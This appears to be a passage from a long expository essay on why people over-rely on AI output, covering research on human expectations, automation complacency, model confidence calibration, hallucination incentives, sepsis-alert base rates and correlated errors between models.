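Users also judge a system by its record, and most have seen only a small part of it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people infer the rest from what they have seen. Survey respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

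For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. People tended to revise more after a wrong answer than after a right one. A correct answer to an easy question barely raised their expectations about a hard one, but a mistake on the easy question lowered them. People would judge a student the same way, which mostly works for students.

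Vafa and colleagues give an example in which the same habit makes a better model do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. A better one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the better model solve a multivariable problem will reasonably give it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, she gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it answers every question correctly. She gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong.

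Real models failed in similar ways. Llama 2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got basic arithmetic wrong, and it tracked the positions of three football players in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people became more confident about the second answer after seeing the first. These are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't measure how often people wrongly infer success on an easy task from success on a hard one.

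The paper's broader claim is that larger models can mislead people more when mistakes are serious. If a wrong answer counts α times as much as a right one, a person should use the model only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers scored eight models on how well predicted human expectations matched the models' actual performance. GPT-4 came first at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, but last at the 99% threshold, with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much weaker model, with 0.392. This last difference is very small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs, so it supports the claim only weakly.

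Other experiments support the idea that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it, and that they overestimated AI systems' performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested how people predict an AI's choices, rather than whether it will answer correctly. People's predictions of an AI's choices resembled their own choices about as closely as their predictions of other people's choices did, but their predictions about other people were considerably more accurate.

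With current systems, skill at one task is a less reliable sign of skill at another than this habit requires. Bengio and colleagues conclude that capabilities remain "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggling to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. An accountant who has watched an assistant explain a difficult tax rule may therefore not check whether it copied the right column, even though that is the check she most needs.

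### The cost of checking

Checking AI answers also takes work, and people use AI partly to reduce their work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI assistance to save them about 69 seconds on a task, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no detectable time on easy ones. Someone who expects a large time saving may well feel that checking carefully defeats the purpose of using AI.

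In a 2010 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias, two ways a person can fail to catch an error she is responsible for catching. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition of complacency, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than she should and performance suffers as a result. A lawyer who never opens a case that an AI assistant has cited is complacent. Automation bias can lead a person to follow the system even after she has checked it, as when a lawyer opens the case, sees that it concerns a different point of law and keeps the assistant's reading anyway. The two overlap because both involve a lack of attention, and according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, both tend to increase under a heavy workload.

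The distinction matters because a link to the case might help the first lawyer but would not help the second. It also protects people from unfair blame. Complacency implies a standard for how often someone ought to check, and a reviewer who samples one document in ten, as her firm requires, will miss errors without being complacent. People tend to check less as a system becomes more reliable, and some of that is sensible.

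In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra effort discourages correction. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to reject fewer figures and let more errors through. Beck and colleagues present this as evidence of harmful mental shortcuts, but accuracy didn't fall (68% with the extra step, 66% without), because people also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Workers spent about as long on screens with a wrong figure as on screens with a right one (54 and 55 seconds), so rushing past the errors doesn't explain why they missed them.

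### Pathologists against the clock

Time pressure ought to make all of this worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI, a real system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

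The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests need tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI moved an expert from wrong to right. On this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good.

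The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the chance that an expert accepts a wrong suggestion. No group repeated the task without AI, so the figure may also include ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

Time pressure made no difference to how often this happened: there were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under the countdown, by 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such a wide spread that could be chance. The better evidence concerns how much weight the experts gave the AI:

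weight on the AI = |final − own| / (|final − AI's| + |final − own|)

"Own" is the expert's first estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. For an expert who first estimated 20% and saw the AI estimate 40%, this increase would raise the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

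Time pressure increased reliance only slightly in this experiment, and greater reliance isn't necessarily a mistake. Averaging two independent estimates is often better than trusting either one, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that following correct advice saves time that a hurried person needs. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure in a hospital laboratory, which comes from the backlog of cases.

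### Stakes and expertise

Apart from the pathologists, nearly all of these participants were members of the public paid small amounts to do short tasks online. Professionals have more to lose from an error and know more about the subject, and either difference could change the results.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes reduce overreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment with these payments, people asked for the model's advice somewhat less often and got more answers right, but they declined to answer only 2% of the time. They lost about six cents a question on average, while people without the model lost about one. Reminding them of the stakes before every question raised the share of "I don't know" answers to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without the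 model. In the experiment on emissions figures, a bonus made no difference, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth of the workers could win it. Older research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance. Doctors and other licensed professionals have far more to lose than ten cents, so professional accountability might have a larger effect than any of these payments.

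Beck and colleagues also surveyed some of their workers about AI a week before the task. Those who viewed it most favourably missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A firm may therefore get less accurate reviews of AI output if it assigns them to its keenest users.

Real expertise seems to help people judge AI answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who merely considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers. Among the pathologists, those with over 15 years' experience gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five, although the less experienced group had only two people. Trials that give physicians deliberately wrong advice test the effect of expertise more directly.

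The emissions task suggests that people need expertise to catch errors that involve the reporting rules. The workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by comparing the number with the table. They caught 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules.

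## Can a model's stated confidence show which answers to check?

A professional who can't check every answer could start with the doubtful ones if the model marked them. Most assistants will state their confidence as a percentage when a user asks. The percentage's usefulness depends on its calibration and discrimination, which Steyvers and colleagues measured in people's estimates.

### Calibration and discrimination

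A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and its accuracy closely matches its confidence at every other level too. Researchers measure this with the same calibration error that Steyvers and colleagues used. It is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by similar confidence. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10.

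A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push this error towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its stated confidence to choose which answers to check. If she has time to check 20 answers out of 100, she will find about four of the 20 wrong ones, the same as if she picked at random.

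A second hypothetical model also gets 80 of 100 answers right. It states 95% confidence for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which four are right. This model is perfectly calibrated too, but a reviewer who checks the 20 low-confidence answers will find 16 of the 20 errors. Its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.875 (counting ties as half), compared with 0.5 for the first model.

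Discrimination depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, so a model that halved all its percentages would score the same. For that reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful in practice. But a reviewer with a fixed amount of time needs only the right ranking. Calibration matters more to a firm that wants a rule such as "check everything below 90%".

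### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because of how developers train and test them. They first show that pre-training would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none. The proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier confuses false statements with true ones, the model must be giving the false ones a good deal of probability, and it will sometimes write them. Roughly:

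rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones

The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

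The argument from rare facts works less well for references to books and articles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the team's journal version, acknowledges that texts usually mention a publication several times, yet models have often invented references. It suggests that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than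 three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question, that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is three points. If a right answer earns one point, a model with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Vafa and colleagues' threshold for when a person should use a model follows the same rule.

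The review shows that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. Training also seems to contribute. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward preferred outputs. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers harms its calibration, even when a program checks the answers.

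### Changes in testing and training since 2025

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, which adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and scores refusals as zero. The company later added it to its main set of tests and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for admitting ignorance, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. AA-Omniscience also measures hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge. The lowest rate among leading models at launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4%, though it has updated the test since launch.

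A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, 67%, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined 9%.

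Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. The models also declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

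Developers have been slower to report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scale AI publishes calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but ranks models by accuracy.

Training a model to respect a stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the threshold during training but failed to produce a consistent strategy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that models can also learn to decline every question.

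### Do models know when they are unsure?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model has no monitor of its own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues published early evidence against this in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked each model for the probability that an answer it had just given was true, and for the probability that it knew the answer to a question. Those models are long out of date, but researchers have since run similar tests on newer ones.

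Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. Discrimination, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, far above the 0.5 expected if confidence were uninformative. The calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, but they are evidence against the claim that models have no information about their own reliability.

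Meyer and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, asking the same question several times and treating agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. It did worse, with discrimination of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, the model gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts. A lawyer who repeats a question and gets the same answer therefore has weaker evidence that it is correct than she might think.

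ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, running each model three times. Some questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if right and 0 if wrong

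A lower Brier score is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects discrimination. The two perfectly calibrated models in the example above, which both got 80 of 100 answers right, would score 0.16 and 0.07.

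Stated confidence is a less encouraging guide on work that resembles an analyst's. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. He also ran a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% right. An analyst who saw "98%" from either model could not tell from that figure that Gemini's answers were wrong more often.

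The contrast with the trivia questions may arise because the errors are of different kinds. A model may be able to detect that a boxer's name is unfamiliar, but if it never opens the document that would change its answer, what it has read may give no reason for doubt.

Models also make poor use of the information they have when deciding whether to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* summarises a test from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), in which researchers told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decline. The models declined about as often whatever the penalty was. Applying a cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards would have improved their scores. But Kalai and colleagues found that models declined more often as the stakes rose, perhaps because these researchers told them the reward for declining rather than the penalty for an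 error.

A model might state low confidence only because a question looks obscure, which an outsider could also notice, so none of this shows that a model inspects its own workings. For a reviewer deciding what to check, the source of the model's stated confidence matters less than whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones on her kind of work.

### Putting risk into words

Professionals may also use a language model to explain another system's forecast. A forecast has a likelihood, such as a 30% chance of cancer, and an uncertainty, meaning how firmly the evidence supports the 30%. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated forecasts with 100 combinations of likelihood and uncertainty. They asked nine models, most of them small, to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases for its likelihood and one of seven for its uncertainty.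 The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the phrases followed the order of the numbers and was reduced for phrases a model never used.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly defaulted to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57 when the researchers defined uncertainty by the spread of the forecast, so the size of the problem depends on the measure. Even so, a doctor who reads such a summary could correctly learn that cancer is unlikely without learning that the estimate is uncertain.

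### Where good averages fail

Good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o had a calibration error of 4% on college biology questions and 48.5% on expert chemistry questions, where it got only 35% right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also struggle in specialised fields. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on formal proofs and found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12. In the highest confidence band, though, GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 and Gemini by 0.12. Accepting the most confident answers would therefore have been much safer with GPT-5.2, a difference the average error did not show.

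A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average but far too high for rare cases. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on all of 1,000 cases and gets 950 right, so its calibration error is zero. If 980 of the cases are common and 20 are rare, it could be right on 940 of the common ones and only ten of the rare ones. For a patient with the rare condition, an answer given with 95% confidence would then have only a 50% chance of being right. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models hallucinate more about rare conditions, for which there is less training text. A hospital can check for this problem by measuring calibration separately for each group of cases, but 20 rare cases will give only a rough estimate.

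Meyer and colleagues warn that the precision of a confidence figure may make people trust it too much, even when the model is well calibrated overall, though they didn't test this. They did find that the figures are less precise than they look. When they reworded the request for a confidence estimate but kept DeepSeek's answers fixed, the estimate moved by about eight percentage points on average, and for 9% of the answers it crossed an 80% cut-off.

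## How can a system that is right on average still do serious harm?

A system's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, so a trivial mistake lowers it as much as a serious one. The harm a system does also depends on which cases it gets wrong, whether anyone notices, and how many other people rely on the same answer. The examples below use invented round numbers unless they cite a source.

### Rare conditions

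Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are seriously ill. A screening tool misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 196 healthy people, so it makes 236 mistakes and is 97.6% accurate. A rule that classifies everyone as healthy makes 200 mistakes, so it is 98% accurate even though it finds none of the sick patients.

The useless rule scores higher because accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equal. If missing a sick patient does even 1.25 times as much harm as a false alarm, the tool does less harm overall than the rule, and for a serious illness the ratio is usually much higher.

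The tool's alerts are also less reliable than its accuracy suggests. It flags 356 people, of whom 160 are ill, so an alert is right 45% of the time. That share depends on the tool's sensitivity (the proportion of sick people it flags, here 80%), its specificity (the proportion of healthy people it leaves alone, here 98%) and the base rate:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

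If a clinic used the same tool on 10,000 people of whom only 20 were ill, the tool would find 16 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alerts would be right, although its overall accuracy would rise slightly, to just under 98%.

Hospitals face this problem with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations, including one published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that it was poor at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the model, at its standard settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

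Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases it scored. Discrimination here means the chance that a patient with sepsis got a higher score than a patient without it.

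| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. But even at MetroHealth, where discrimination was best, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis. Oregon's alerts were right more often despite weaker discrimination, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

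The alerts look even worse when researchers count them individually. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to investigate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports discrimination of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

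False alerts alone don't make the model harmful. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, it may be worth checking five patients to find one who has it. The danger is that staff learn to ignore the alerts, which is the disuse Parasuraman and Riley described. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

### Errors that fall unevenly

The Epic results also show that a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a model will work at a particular hospital. The Michigan hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections acquired outside hospital than with those acquired inside, which would explain its weaker results at the two centres that treat the most complex patients.

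Some patients get no usable score. The model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before that point. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from their analysis. A model that catches 60% of the remaining patients catches about 42% of all sepsis patients, though doctors may need less help to recognise people who are already so ill. The study also counted only patients whom doctors eventually tested and treated for infection, so its figures omit anyone whose sepsis went unnoticed.

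Wong and colleagues found no major sign that the model did disproportionately badly for patients of any particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Its performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was. A hospital that checks only for demographic differences could therefore miss a difference in how well the model detects infections that begin at home and those that begin on the ward.

An average error rate also depends on the mix of patients, so a rate measured correctly at one clinic can be wrong for another. Suppose a tool at one clinic gets 3% of cases wrong in a group of 9,000 patients and 13% wrong in a group of 1,000. It makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 cases, an error rate of 4%. If the two groups are the same size at a second clinic, the same tool will get 8% of cases wrong there.

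Conditions can also change in ways that earlier tests did not cover. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system might be given an unfamiliar kind of case and still confidently predict a low risk of cancer. The system is least reliable in such cases, but a busy clinician who is used to its being right has no particular reason to check and may stop considering other explanations.

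### Errors that nobody catches

A mistake that a reviewer corrects costs some time, while one that she misses reaches the patient or client. The expected harm from a system is therefore:

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × cost of an undetected error

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Then 200 errors get through. Now suppose a better system gets 4% wrong, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 40% of the errors. Then 240 get through. More errors get through because the share that reviewers miss has tripled, while the error rate has fallen only by a factor of 2.5.

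Inattention can cancel out a moderate improvement in a system, but not a very large one, unless the remaining errors are also more harmful. If the error rate fell below 2%, fewer than 200 errors would get through even if nobody checked anything.

A falling detection rate doesn't always mean that reviewers have become careless. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in copying digits and 50 that only someone who knows the reporting rules would spot. At the rates in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment (82% for digit errors and 31% for rule errors), reviewers would catch 56.5% of the errors, and 43.5 errors would get through. If an update removes all the digit errors, the detection rate falls to 31% even though the reviewers are just as attentive. Harm also falls, because only 34.5 errors now get through.

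*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why attention itself might fall. Its central irony is that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and cockpits, and she didn't run an experiment of her own.

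In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

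This experiment compared steady with changing reliability, although people often cite it as evidence that reliable systems make operators complacent. Participants whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Competing tasks therefore seem to have contributed more to missed failures than boredom did, at least over half-hour sessions. A doctor who reviews AI drafts between patients also has many competing tasks.

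*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people monitoring a simulated aviation display did much worse when the system was as reliable as real ones. They got worse still with experience, and those who trusted the system more monitored it less well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking can become more expensive as a system improves and its errors become rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

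For these reasons, people probably catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it gets better. The best evidence on whether that share falls far enough to leave people worse off comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one, who spent more time and effort on them. The experiment measured the accuracy of final decisions made by professionals in their own field. But a hospital can't use this one experiment to predict whether the share of errors its doctors catch will fall to 70% or to 40% when a language model improves.

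People may also be poor at catching the AI's errors in the cases where checking matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, the kind a sensible firm would send to a person. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who saw the AI's output on these questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

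### Many small chances of error

A low error rate per item can still produce a high error rate per document. If a brief contains 30 citations, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false citation = 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

A lawyer could truthfully call the tool 99% accurate and still file a false citation in about one in four briefs, which is enough to get her into trouble with a court. To bring that chance below 5%, the tool would have to get more than 99.8% of citations right.

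The 26% figure assumes that errors are independent. Over 100 such briefs, the tool will produce about 30 false citations whether or not they are. Independent errors will be spread over about 26 briefs. If errors cluster, perhaps because the tool is less reliable in one area of law, a few briefs will contain several each and more will contain none. Clustering makes errors easier to find, since a lawyer who spots one false citation will probably check the rest.

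The problem is worse for agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because each step depends on the one before. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this repeated exposure to error from contamination, in which the agent keeps a wrong result and uses it again. For example, an agent that misreads a patient's weight early on may calculate every later dose from the wrong weight. A reviewer who checks only the last calculation will miss the mistake because the arithmetic is correct.

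Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, and these percentages understate how well a system performs if it does so reliably. But organisations don't seem to rely on agents to correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A second opinion is valuable because the second person probably won't make the same mistake as the first. They are more likely to make the same mistake if both consult the same model, or two models that tend to fail on the same questions.

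Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two systems judging whether claims are true. If the first is wrong with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% made errors independently, both would be wrong on 0.5% of claims. If the weaker system also made every error the better one made, both would be wrong on 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' answers, which would give about 2.1%. In 10,000 claims, the better system makes 500 errors. An independent second system would detect 450 of them (90%) by disagreeing, but with a correlation of 0.25 it would detect only about 287 (57%).

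Language models share errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably has a harmless cause, since a good test-writer includes a wrong option that looks right, and people choose it too. Even so, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears.

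Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also had simple classifiers judge the claims from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each system's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

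Adding more models runs into the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on the average correlation r between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.391, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were often divided, so some of the panel's errors may have been defensible readings.

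Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17 (5.2%). No system that chooses among those models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could get more than 94.8% of the problems right. The exact ceiling is uncertain because 17 is a small number and some of those apparent failures could be errors in the answer key.

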